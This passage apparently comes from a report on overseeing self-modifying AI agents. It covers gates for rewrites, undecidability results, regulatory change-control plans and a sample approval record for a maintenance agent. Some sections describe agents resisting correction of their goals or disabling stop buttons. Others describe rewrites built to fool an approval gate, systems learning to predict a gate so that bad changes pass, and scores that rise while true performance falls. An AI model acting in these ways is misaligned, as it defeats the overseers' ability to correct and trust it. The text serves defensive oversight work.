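An outside overseer can do the same. They can find out what would happen if the program took the ten by copying it, replacing the copy's final output with "take the ten" and running it. The copy gets ten dollars. Because the edited copy is a different program from the original, there is no contradiction in it taking the ten. Most of the methods in earlier sections already work like this, so the five-and-ten problem mainly affects systems that reason about themselves.

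The overseer still has to specify exactly what they edit. Suppose the maintenance agent asked for permission at job 20, and the overseer wants to know what would have happened if it hadn't. They could override that one action or change the rule in the agent's instructions. After the override, the agent would probably ask again at job 21. It might also notice that its action didn't match its reasoning, and behave oddly as a result.

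Editing one copy of an agent isn't enough when other copies make the same decision. Suppose a company runs the maintenance agent on two servers, each with a copy of the same folder. Both agents currently keep their copy of the folder. A proposed rewrite would make an agent delete any folder that also exists on the other server. Both agents do their clean-up at the same moment every night.

| What the overseer edits | What the agents do | Result |
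|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both keep the folder | Two copies remain |
| One agent | One deletes and the other keeps | One copy remains |
| Both agents | Both see a duplicate and delete | The folder is gone |

The company would install the rewrite on both servers, so only the last row describes what would happen. If the overseer edits only one agent, the rewrite looks safe. The overseer can avoid this mistake by listing every place where the same code makes the decision and editing them all together.

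Checking an alternative behaviour is harder when another party predicts the agent without running a copy. For example, a supplier's system might grant access to shared storage only if it predicts that the maintenance agent will ask before deleting. In the recorded run, it correctly predicted that the agent would ask, and granted access. The overseer wants to know what would have happened if the agent had deleted a shared folder without asking. If they edit the agent after the supplier's decision, the folder is lost. If they edit it before the decision and the supplier's system detects the change, the agent never gets access and the folder survives.

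These answers address different questions, so the overseer can't determine which is right by running more copies. The first is about a sudden fault in an agent that others trust, and the second is about releasing an agent that works differently and that others can examine. The second is usually more relevant to a deployment decision, so the overseer should make the edit before anyone forms an expectation and let the other systems respond to the edited version.

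Some cases remain unclear. If the supplier's system made its prediction by reasoning about the agent's code, the overseer cannot make a consistent edit to find out what would have happened had *that same code* produced a different output. But overseers rarely need to ask this, because they can ask about a specific alternative program instead.

### When a rational agent would keep its goals

A system that can prove things about its successors might still choose rewrites that change its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when a perfectly rational agent would do this. The outcome depends on how the agent answers its own what-if queries about rewrites:

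| How the agent values the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the goals its future self will have | Replaces its goals with ones that are trivially easy to satisfy |
| By its current goals, assuming that rewrites won't affect its later behaviour | May damage itself by accident, because it sees no cost in a rewrite |
| By its current goals, predicting how the rewritten version will behave | Makes only rewrites that serve its current goals |

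They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in the third case. The Gödel machine falls into this case because it takes the consequences of each rewrite into account and evaluates them with its present utility function.

"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's own goals. If those goals are wrong, the third kind of agent would resist having them corrected, since a corrected successor would be worse at achieving the current goals. The result also assumes perfect rationality. A real agent might predict its successor's behaviour badly, in which case even the third method gives no guarantee.

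### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes to influence an agent's choices by changing the what-if query it answers. The agent learns a model of the world, and its designers specify an edited version of that model. The agent works out which action would be best in the edited world and takes that action in the real one.

Holtman represents worlds as diagrams of causes and effects, and an edit replaces one part of the diagram. In a simple example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In the edited world, the red die has a six on every side. If the green die lands the same way in both worlds, the score is higher in the edited world with probability 5/6, because that is the chance that a normal red die lands below six.

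Counterfactual planning can remove an agent's reasons to interfere with its controls. An agent has a reason to disable its stop button if it expects that someone will press the button and that this will reduce its reward. If the agent plans as if the button did nothing, it gains nothing by disabling it. Holtman uses this method to design an emergency stop and an interlock that halts the agent before an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway series of self-improvements. Another design lets people revise the agent's reward function through a terminal while suppressing its incentive to manipulate them.

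An overseer could apply the idea to the maintenance agent by having it plan as if rule A would stay in force whatever it wrote in its instructions. Replacing rule A would then take time and bring no benefit, so the agent would have no reason to try. But, similar to the second row of the table above, an agent that plans as if its instructions can't change also has no reason to protect them, and might overwrite them while tidying a directory. The overseer would still need to remove the agent's permission to edit the file containing its instructions.

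The agent must also have a planner that works from an explicit model of the world, so that designers can edit that model. Most current language model agents don't have such a planner. The planner would have to be in the fixed layer too, because an agent that could rewrite it could go back to planning in the real world.

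## What no checking procedure can decide, and what limits on the system restore

An overseer can prove useful facts about particular rewrites. But mathematicians have known since the 1950s that, for most questions about behaviour, no automatic procedure gives the right answer for every rewrite the system could propose. The overseer can recover a good deal of what this result rules out by limiting what the system may do.

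### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in a 1951 dissertation. It covers properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. The property must also be *non-trivial*, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. The theorem therefore covers "never deletes anything without approval" but not "contains the delete command", which a computer can check by searching the program's text.

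Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure both halts on every program and always answers correctly whether the program has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result about the *halting problem*, according to which no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Take any program M and build a new program from it:

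1. Run M in a closed environment where it can't delete anything.
2. If M stops, delete a folder without approval.

The new program breaks the rule exactly when M stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program breaks the rule would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a construction of this kind to argue that no program can decide in general whether an AI system will cause harm.

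Programs that are hard to judge can be short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, so no practical test would catch the program misbehaving. Proving the program safe would mean proving the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

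Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. An overseer can still get a correct answer about a particular program. For example, a program that has no delete command and can't run other code clearly deletes nothing. Procedures can also cover a restricted class of programs, as the model checkers for self-modifying pushdown systems do. A procedure that is allowed to answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer.

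### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

A procedure that may run for ever can do more than one that must halt, but how much more depends on the requirement. Pérez-Acle examined three:

| Requirement | Can a procedure eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publishes the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
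| Eventually answers every request | No | No |

The first requirement is a safety property, so watching a program can reveal a violation but can't rule one out. The secrecy requirement is harder to check because one of the two runs may stop producing output, and an observer can't tell whether it has stopped running or is only slow. The third requirement is a liveness property, so observation can confirm neither a violation nor compliance, no matter how long the observer waits or how many requests the program answers.

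Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often these difficulties arise. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest ones, with 24 instructions, watching for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Hard cases therefore seem rare among random programs. This is only mildly reassuring, because language models don't write random programs, and a system that keeps submitting rewrites to the same gate may learn what gets past it.

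### A rewrite that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to gates. They treat the current agent as a program p and a proposed rewrite as a program q. The true score J(p) is 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The rewrite is an improvement if J(q) > J(p).

The gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

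Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. Consider a rewrite q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

The program q runs the gate on its own description, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted something that is not an improvement, and if it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement. Every gate that always halts is therefore unsound or incomplete.

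The argument depends on the gate always halting. If the gate ran forever on q, q would never output anything and would score 0, so the gate would be right not to accept it. Counting "no verdict within an hour" as a rejection would not help the overseer, because the gate would then always halt, and a version of q written for the timed gate would defeat it.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. For the maintenance agent, a rewrite could follow rule B if the gate accepts the rewrite and rule A if the gate rejects it.

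Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof adds a concrete rewrite on which a given gate fails. They also wrote their main theorems, including the next two, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

An overseer loses little by rejecting q, because there will usually be other ways to improve the agent. The more realistic danger is a system that learns to predict the gate's decisions and uses those predictions to get bad rewrites accepted. It doesn't need the gate's code for this, since past decisions and reviewers' comments may be enough.

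### Looking for just one good rewrite

Moser and colleagues also consider a *searcher*, a program that takes a list of proposed rewrites and returns one improvement if the list contains any. This is a weaker requirement than a verdict on every rewrite, but the searcher fails even when given the code of the program that generates the list.

They construct a generator that proposes q first and then proposes the unchanged agent p for ever. This time, q runs the searcher on the generator's code. It outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. Every possible result is a mistake:

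| The searcher returns | Score of q | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0 | It picked a rewrite that is not an improvement |
| p | 1 | It picked the unchanged agent |
| Nothing | 1 | It missed q, which is an improvement |

This result goes further than Rice's theorem, which is about classifying programs rather than finding a single good one. However, it requires the searcher to work for every possible generator. An overseer who controls how the system generates proposals can rule out the generator that makes the searcher fail.

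### Randomness, secrecy and human judgement

The result also applies to a gate that makes random choices. Suppose a gate flips three coins and is wrong about any given proposal at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could run the gate on all eight possible sequences of flips and accept the proposal if at least four of them lead to acceptance. This program would always be right, which is impossible. The same method works for any number of flips.

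Hiding the gate makes it harder for the system to construct q, but q still exists. Secrecy therefore helps against a particular attacker but doesn't restore the guarantee, and it loses its effect if the system sees enough of the gate's decisions. A gate that remembers earlier proposals can also be defeated, because for each state of its memory some rewrite defeats it.

The theorem applies only to automatic procedures, so it doesn't cover human judgement. Moser and colleagues conclude that automation alone can't provide the guarantee, and that the theorem leaves room for decisions grounded outside the loop. People can still judge wrongly, however. A human reviewer would get stuck on the Goldbach program too, and the human in the maintenance example misses 5% of wrongful deletions. Human review is worth having because people can use information that the gate lacks, such as what a folder is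 for.

### Why proof-based gates miss good rewrites

An overseer can give up completeness and accept only rewrites that come with a checkable proof. This check is sound if its axioms are true, but it will reject infinitely many good rewrites. This limit applies even if the proof checker is outside the system, unlike the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a system reasons about its own proofs.

A computer could in principle list everything that a fixed proof system can prove, by trying all possible proofs in order of length, but no computer can list every program that never performs a forbidden action. If it could, it could also list every program that never stops, which would solve the halting problem. Some safe programs therefore have no proof of safety in the system. There must be infinitely many of them, because if there were finitely many, someone could complete the list by adding them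 by hand.

Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that a given gate will fail to approve. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the gate would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound gate can't accept any such proof, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is not much longer than the gate's own checker. In trials with four simple checkers, it was about 940 characters longer.

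Moser and colleagues reach the same conclusion about improvements on their score, though in their case the gap comes from the current agent. If the overseer already knows that the current agent scores 0, a record of the run in which the new agent outputs 1 is enough to prove the improvement. But there may be no proof that the current agent scores 0, because it may be running forever.

In practice, an overseer will probably lose more good rewrites because nobody finds a proof in time than because no proof exists.

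### What a time limit restores

The guarantees return if the overseer limits the running time and the number of proposals. Let the *bounded score* J_T be 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate considers at most B proposals and allows the system at most T_E steps to generate each one. It then works as follows:

1. Run the current agent for up to T steps and record its score.
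2. Generate the next proposal, skipping it if this takes more than T_E steps.
3. Run the proposal for up to T steps, and return it if it scores higher than the current agent.
4. If no proposal scores higher, report that there is none.

This procedure always halts, returns only proposals that raise the bounded score, and finds an improvement if the proposals generated in time include one. It takes at most about T + B × (T_E + T) steps. With 100 proposals and both limits set to a million steps, that is 201 million steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

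The rewrite q no longer causes trouble because it has to run the whole gate before it can output anything. The gate takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between agents, but the gate has to be able to calculate them in advance.

Agents that interact with their surroundings need further limits. Moser and colleagues assume a finite set of actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a cap on computation at each step, and exactly known probabilities and rewards. The gate can then calculate the expected score by following every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10^20 histories, so the overseer would have to sample them and accept some uncertainty.

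Pérez-Acle proved that a checker which is always right about what programs do in their first T steps must spend roughly T steps on some of them, which is about as long as running them would take. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers early enough, the program can do this within its first T steps, making the prediction wrong. A faster checker must therefore sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

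### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

A gate that is right about the bounded score in every round can still accept a series of rewrites that make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example with 2k tasks, in which version i:

- answers i tasks correctly within the time limit
- answers 2k − 2i tasks correctly, but only after the time limit
- answers i tasks wrongly

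Its measured score is i, while its true score is 2k − i. With k = 3 there are six tasks:

| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three rewrites raises the measured score by one, so the gate accepts them all, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. Nobody is trying to deceive the gate, and none of the programs refers to itself.

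The maintenance agent could follow this path. Suppose a test contains three harmless deletions and three wrongful ones. The original agent asks about all six, and the human answers every request correctly but takes an hour. The test stops each job after ten minutes, so the agent scores 0. Each rewrite then stops the agent asking about one harmless deletion and one wrongful one. The score rises by one point for the harmless deletion, and the wrongful one does not lower it because that job already counted as a failure when the agent asked.

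Moser and colleagues recommend using the short limit for routine rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. Here a two-hour limit would give the scores 6, 5, 4 and 3. The overseer also needs the original version's score under the longer limit, since a score of 3 alone doesn't show a decline. The overseer has to keep the old versions too, because several bad rewrites may already be in service by the time of the longer check.

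The longer checks also miss anything that takes longer than their limit. It is still an open question how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to their schedule.

The example proves that this kind of drift is possible, but not that it is common. An overseer would probably notice something wrong with a test on which a perfect agent scores 0. But milder versions are easy to imagine, because self-improving systems may reward speed, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent's selection formula does.

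### Can anyone permanently certify a general AI system?

According to an argument published in 2026, nobody can permanently certify a general AI system as safe. The argument represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version into its successor. Under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every version whether it and its successor have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). On this argument, an overseer who knows the present version is safe can't tell in advance whether the next one will be, unless the system has stopped changing, in which case it is not general.

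As stated in the argument, the claim about safety status is Rice's theorem applied to a different property. The inference about an overseer who already knows that the present version is safe doesn't follow, though it would add something new if it did. Suppose "safe" means that the agent finishes every job without causing harm, and every rewrite wipes the agent's code so that its successor does nothing. An overseer who knows that the present version is safe can conclude that the next one won't be. Yet no procedure can decide for every version whether its safety status will stay the same, because it stays the same exactly when the version is already unsafe, and no procedure can decide that for every version.

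For some rules of self-modification, no general procedure can decide whether an agent's successor is safe, even if the present version is known to be safe. For example, a safe agent might print the code of some program M, and its successor might run M and delete everything if M stops. Checking the successor then requires deciding whether M stops, which no procedure can do for every M. Rice's theorem already leads us to expect such cases.

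The claim that only unchanging systems can have a permanent certificate is also too strong. If the delete command is in the fixed layer and requires approval, the maintenance agent can keep changing indefinitely and still never delete anything without approval. Under the argument, a system can have restrictions like this but is then less general, so the conclusion depends largely on defining a general system as one that can rewrite itself without restriction.

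The paper makes two further claims relevant to an overseer. The first is that a system can always behave well wherever a checker looks and badly elsewhere. This is true of a checker that only observes behaviour in a finite number of situations, but not of a proof about the code. The second is that using one AI system to supervise another leads to an endless regress. This assumes that the supervisors can modify themselves too. As with a chain of gates, the overseer can end the regress by keeping a supervisor in the fixed layer, though the ordinary problem of whether that supervisor is good enough remains.

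*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. But a question that is undecidable across all programs can still be easy to answer for the one program the overseer wants to deploy.

### Restricting what the overseer deploys

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but argue that nobody has to deploy an arbitrary program. Designers can build infinitely many systems with a required property by starting with parts that provably have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

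This suits self-modification because the overseer can let the system make any rewrite that uses only approved parts and combinations. However, only some properties of the parts carry over to their combinations. If two steps each delete nothing without approval, running one after the other also deletes nothing without approval. But if each deletes at most one folder, running both may delete two.

Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that every system halts. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, an overseer could in principle check all 2^L inputs. But even a 40-character prompt takes 320 bits, so there are about 2 × 10^96 possible inputs. A more practical design checks each output as the network produces it and substitutes a harmless default if the output is unacceptable. Writing a program that recognises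 unacceptable outputs is then the difficult part.

An agent calls its model repeatedly, and the loop may never end even if each call does. A counter in the fixed layer solves this by stopping the agent after a set number of steps, however the agent behaves. Melo and colleagues also propose a penalty that grows with running time, but this works only if the agent responds to it.

Guaranteed halting alone does not make other properties decidable, though they suggest it does. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample: a program that takes a number n, runs some machine M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The program always halts, but no procedure can decide for every M whether the program outputs 1 for any n. The overseer therefore has to limit the inputs as well, for example by approving the maintenance agent for 50 jobs of limited size.

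Finite memory makes everything decidable in principle, since a deterministic machine with m bits has only 2^m states and must eventually repeat itself. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit. This seems optimistic, because 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second, or 38 years on a million such processors.

A gate can be useful without classifying every program correctly. Pérez-Acle suggests that the overseer should decide which programs the gate must accept, and then find a checkable set that contains all of them and nothing forbidden. The set may include or exclude other safe programs. The Linux kernel uses this approach for small extensions called eBPF programs. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

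Simple restrictions can exclude many safe systems. In Pérez-Acle's tests on very small machines, a rule that banned the forbidden action from the code never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47% of those with five. An overseer who finds such a rule too strict can allow the action under conditions that the fixed layer enforces, as with the redesigned delete command.

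*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system built on similar principles, in which the self-improvement loop can only tighten its own restrictions. A program checks every case in a bounded model to confirm that no action can bypass the safety controls, so the guarantee covers only that model. The developers also run the checker on deliberately broken models to make sure it can detect a failure.

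The following table separates what no amount of computing power can achieve from what is possible but may cost too much:

| Task | Kind of limit | Example | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide correctly for every program whether it ever breaks a rule | Principle | The program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture | Restrict the programs, or allow "don't know" |
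| Accept every improvement and nothing else, with no limit on running time | Principle | The rewrite that is good if rejected and bad if accepted | Give up some good rewrites, or limit running time |
| Prove the safety of every safe program in one proof system | Principle | The program that searches for a proof of its own safety | Accept only programs that come with proofs |
| Detect every loss of quality with one fixed time limit | Principle | The agent whose measured score rises from 0 to 3 while its true score falls from 6 to 3 | Repeat the test occasionally with a longer limit |
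| Predict without error what any program does in its first T steps | Cost | About T steps of checking for some programs | Run the program in a sandbox |
| Check every input to a network | Cost | 2 × 10^96 inputs for a 40-character prompt | Check each output as it appears |
| Follow a machine through all its possible states | Cost | 38 million years for 80 bits of memory | Check a smaller model or a simpler component |

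## Turning the answers into a deployment decision

An overseer's best option is usually to approve the tested version together with a stated range of rewrites that may take effect without a new decision. Approving only the tested version would require a new decision after every rewrite, which is impractical if the system rewrites itself daily, and approving whatever the system becomes would make the tests pointless.

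The range has to be defined so that a program can check whether a rewrite is in it. For example, if the range is "any edit to the agent's notes after which it still passes these tests", a gate in the fixed layer can compare the files and run the tests. Defining it as "any rewrite that keeps the agent safe" would not work, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide this for every rewrite.

The tests should compare each new version with the one the overseer approved, not just with the version before it. If the limit only stops the job completion rate from falling more than one percentage point per rewrite, the agent could be 20 points worse after 20 rewrites without ever breaking it.

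If a rewrite falls outside the range, the gate should hold it and leave the current version running. The overseer can then reject it, or investigate it with a new what-if query and perhaps approve a wider range. A change could also take effect without passing the gate, for example if the inventory missed a file that the agent can edit. The overseer should then stop the agent, restore the last approved version and check everything the agent did after the change.

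### The US plan for medical devices

Makers of medical devices have a similar problem, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise significant changes to a device as well as the device itself. A law from December 2022, now in the U.S. Code as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, lets a manufacturer make a change without a further application if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already approved.

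The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends three parts. Imagine software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and a manufacturer that wants to retrain it for a new make of scanner:

- The *description of modifications* specifies what will change and how this will affect performance. Here, the manufacturer will retrain the software on scans from the new make so that it works as well on those as on others.
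- The *modification protocol* specifies how the manufacturer will make and test the change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that it also includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance, such as finding at least 95% of strokes in scans the software hasn't seen.
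- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks. For example, retraining might make the software worse on the old scanners.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the manufacturer later makes a listed change exactly as the protocol prescribes, it only has to document the change, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. In that case, the FDA has checked the method in advance but doesn't check the retrained software before release. If the change isn't in the plan, or the retrained software fails the acceptance criteria, the ordinary rules on device modifications apply and may require a new submission.

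Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* says the changes may be automatic and may differ from one site to another, so US law can already accommodate a device that updates itself. However, every change has to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, also says that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", not every change a manufacturer might make. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says plans are unsuitable for repairs for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations and most changes that need new clinical data. For instance, the stroke software's plan could not extend its use to children.

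Two rules in the statute are worth copying. The first covers the many devices that reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. It allows a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore can't get a faulty device cleared by promising to repair it later, and an overseer should likewise reject an agent that will be safe only after its next rewrite.

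The other rule is that only the version from before the planned changes may serve as a predicate, so versions the FDA never examined can't become the standard for the next device. This is a good precedent for comparing every successor with the version the overseer approved.

The plan fits self-modifying agents imperfectly because nobody can list every note the maintenance agent will write. Its overseer has to approve a kind of change instead of a specific one, so testing each rewrite matters more than it does for a device whose planned changes the FDA has reviewed one by one.

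### The EU rule on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. The provider, or sometimes an outside body, checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

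Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to include an agent that rewrites its notes and scripts. It also lists a change of software architecture among the changes that can call for a new assessment. A provider whose agent may restructure its own harness would be wise to describe such restructuring in advance.

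Because the exception covers changes in performance, the provider has to predict how well the system will work after it has changed, which is an interventional query. Neither passage states how wide the range of changes may be or how strong the evidence must be, so a provider could try to describe the range so broadly that almost nothing falls outside it. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes protects better against this.

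The exception is still in force. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 43(3) but left Article 43(4) unchanged. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, the first of which were due in August 2026. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

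A system already on the market by the relevant date has to meet these duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An older system may never have had an assessment in which its provider could specify changes in advance, so if it rewrites itself extensively, it could become subject to all the high-risk rules at once.

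Providers must also monitor their systems in use. The European Union dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

| | US plan | EU exception |
|---|---|---|
| Described in advance | Each change, the method, the acceptance criteria, the benefits and risks | Changes to the system and its performance |
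| Who checks the description | The FDA | The provider or an outside body |
| When a permitted change happens | The manufacturer follows the protocol and documents the result | No new assessment |
| Left to monitoring | How the changed device performs in use | Whether the changed system still meets the requirements in use |
| When a change falls outside | Ordinary modification rules, possibly a new submission | A new assessment if the modification is substantial |

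The maintenance agent is probably neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, so its overseer would adopt these rules by choice.

### Thresholds for recursive self-improvement

Both laws focus mainly on whether somebody planned a change. But a series of planned changes can still make a system far more capable than anyone expected. *Recursive self-improvement* occurs when an AI system makes itself more capable and the improved version then makes further improvements. Several groups want a threshold beyond which developers would have to slow down, report or stop.

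No such threshold has general support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute plans to identify thresholds, develop procedures for escalating warnings and write guidance with developers, but it does not yet ask them to meet a particular threshold. The institute's Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, considers how to tell true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

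One possible threshold concerns how the speed of improvement depends on the capability already reached. Let C be a measure of capability, and suppose that

dC/dt = a × C^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential and C never reaches infinity. If p is greater than 1, C reaches infinity after a time of 1/(a × (p − 1)) when it starts at 1. With a = 0.1 per year, this takes 10 years for p = 2 and 100 years for p = 1.1. Limits on power and computer chips would stop real growth much earlier. A small error in p can change the conclusion, and there is no agreed unit for C. A benchmark score is a poor substitute because it can't rise above 100%.

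Other proposals restrict how the work is done, which is easier to check. In 2024, a group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, issued with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

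*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes a more detailed system. An AI that does research would work in a sandbox and act only through a gateway, which is ordinary software that records every action and allows only pre-approved operations. Before each project, people would sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work could go ahead at full speed, but changes to the training process or the evaluations would need a written case and human approval, as would every successor model.

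One monitoring model from the same company would check every action. A second, from a different company, would check every non-routine action and a sample of the routine ones. Either model could freeze the work, but only a person on an independent outside panel could restart it.

The gateway is the strongest part of this design, because it works even if nobody can predict what the AI will try. The second monitor is harder to arrange, since a company would have to show its research to a competitor's model. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the company would have to be willing or legally required to do this. They tested the design on paper against five invented incidents based on behaviour seen in experiments, and it stopped three before they took effect. A trial with a working system would be much better evidence.

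Somebody also needs the authority to act on the thresholds. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises recent Californian and federal proposals for allowing emergency shutdowns without defining what evidence would justify one. Voluntary thresholds can change quickly. Anthropic put three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, into effect between late April and early July 2026. An overseer who relies on such a policy should note which version they used.

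### A decision record for the maintenance agent

The original maintenance agent isn't ready for approval. Under rule A, its estimated chance of 50 clean jobs ranges from 0.93 to 0.97, so the true chance may be below the required 0.95. The agent could also replace rule A with rule B.

The overseer therefore asks the company to switch to the redesigned delete command, which itself requires approval, and to have a second person review every request. In a test with 119 wrongful requests, at least one of the two reviewers caught each one, so we can be 95% confident that the pair misses fewer than 2.5% of wrongful requests.

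If s is the share of jobs with a wrongful request and m is the share of those requests that both reviewers miss, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − s × m)^50

The highest plausible value of s is 3.1%. At that value, with m at 2.5%, the chance of a clean run is 0.962, which is high enough for the overseer to let rewrites raise s by up to half a percentage point. The full increase would lower the chance to 0.956.

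To enforce this limit, the gate runs each new version on 1,060 past jobs in a sandbox. It rejects the version if it makes even one wrongful request that the approved version didn't make. The chance of accepting a version that exceeds the limit is then at most 0.5%, so ten rewrites use up an error budget of 5%.

The estimate of s has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the estimate of m has a 5% chance. Adding the gate's 5% gives 12.5%, so the overseer can be at least 87.5% confident in the answer. Here is the record:

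| Entry | Maintenance agent, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved for runs of 50 jobs on the company's current servers |
| Permitted rewrites | Up to ten changes to the agent's notes and its own scripts, each after passing the gate. No changes to its instructions or to anything that runs with administrator rights |
| Property | At least a 95% chance that a run of 50 jobs contains no wrongful deletion |
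| Methods | Symbolic execution of the delete command, a probability model of the reviewers' mistakes, and sandbox tests of each rewrite |
| Answer | The command never deletes without two approvals (proved). The chance of a clean run is at least 0.956, with at least 87.5% confidence |
| Assumptions | The agent can't destroy files in any other way. Future jobs resemble past ones. The reviewers stay as careful as they were in the test. The supplier doesn't change the model |
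| Events that require a new query | A rewrite outside the range, or an eleventh one. A new model, tool or server. A folder that disappears without two approvals. Four wrongful deletions within 1,000 jobs. Reviewers who miss four of the 40 fake wrongful requests they get each month |
| Way back | A full copy of version 1, including its notes and scripts, where the agent can't write. Backups of deleted folders for 90 days. An engineer has practised restoring both |
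| Responsible | The named person who can stop the agent, and a deputy |

Returning to version 1 also depends on the supplier keeping the old model available, because its copy won't behave as before with a different model.

### How the record would reveal a bad decision

Some mistakes are visible before deployment. Suppose a hurried overseer had approved the original agent with these entries:

| Entry | Hurried version |
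|---|---|
| Permitted rewrites | Anything in the agent's own files |
| Property | At least a 95% chance of 50 clean jobs |
| Answer | 0.951 |
| Assumptions | 2% of jobs contain a wrongful deletion, and the human catches 95% of them |

The first and third entries don't match, though each looks reasonable by itself. The agent's files include the sentence that contains rule A, so the agent may adopt rule B, which gives only a 0.364 chance of a clean run. The answer also omits its range of 0.93 to 0.97, which extends below the requirement. A colleague could find both mistakes by reading the record, without testing anything.

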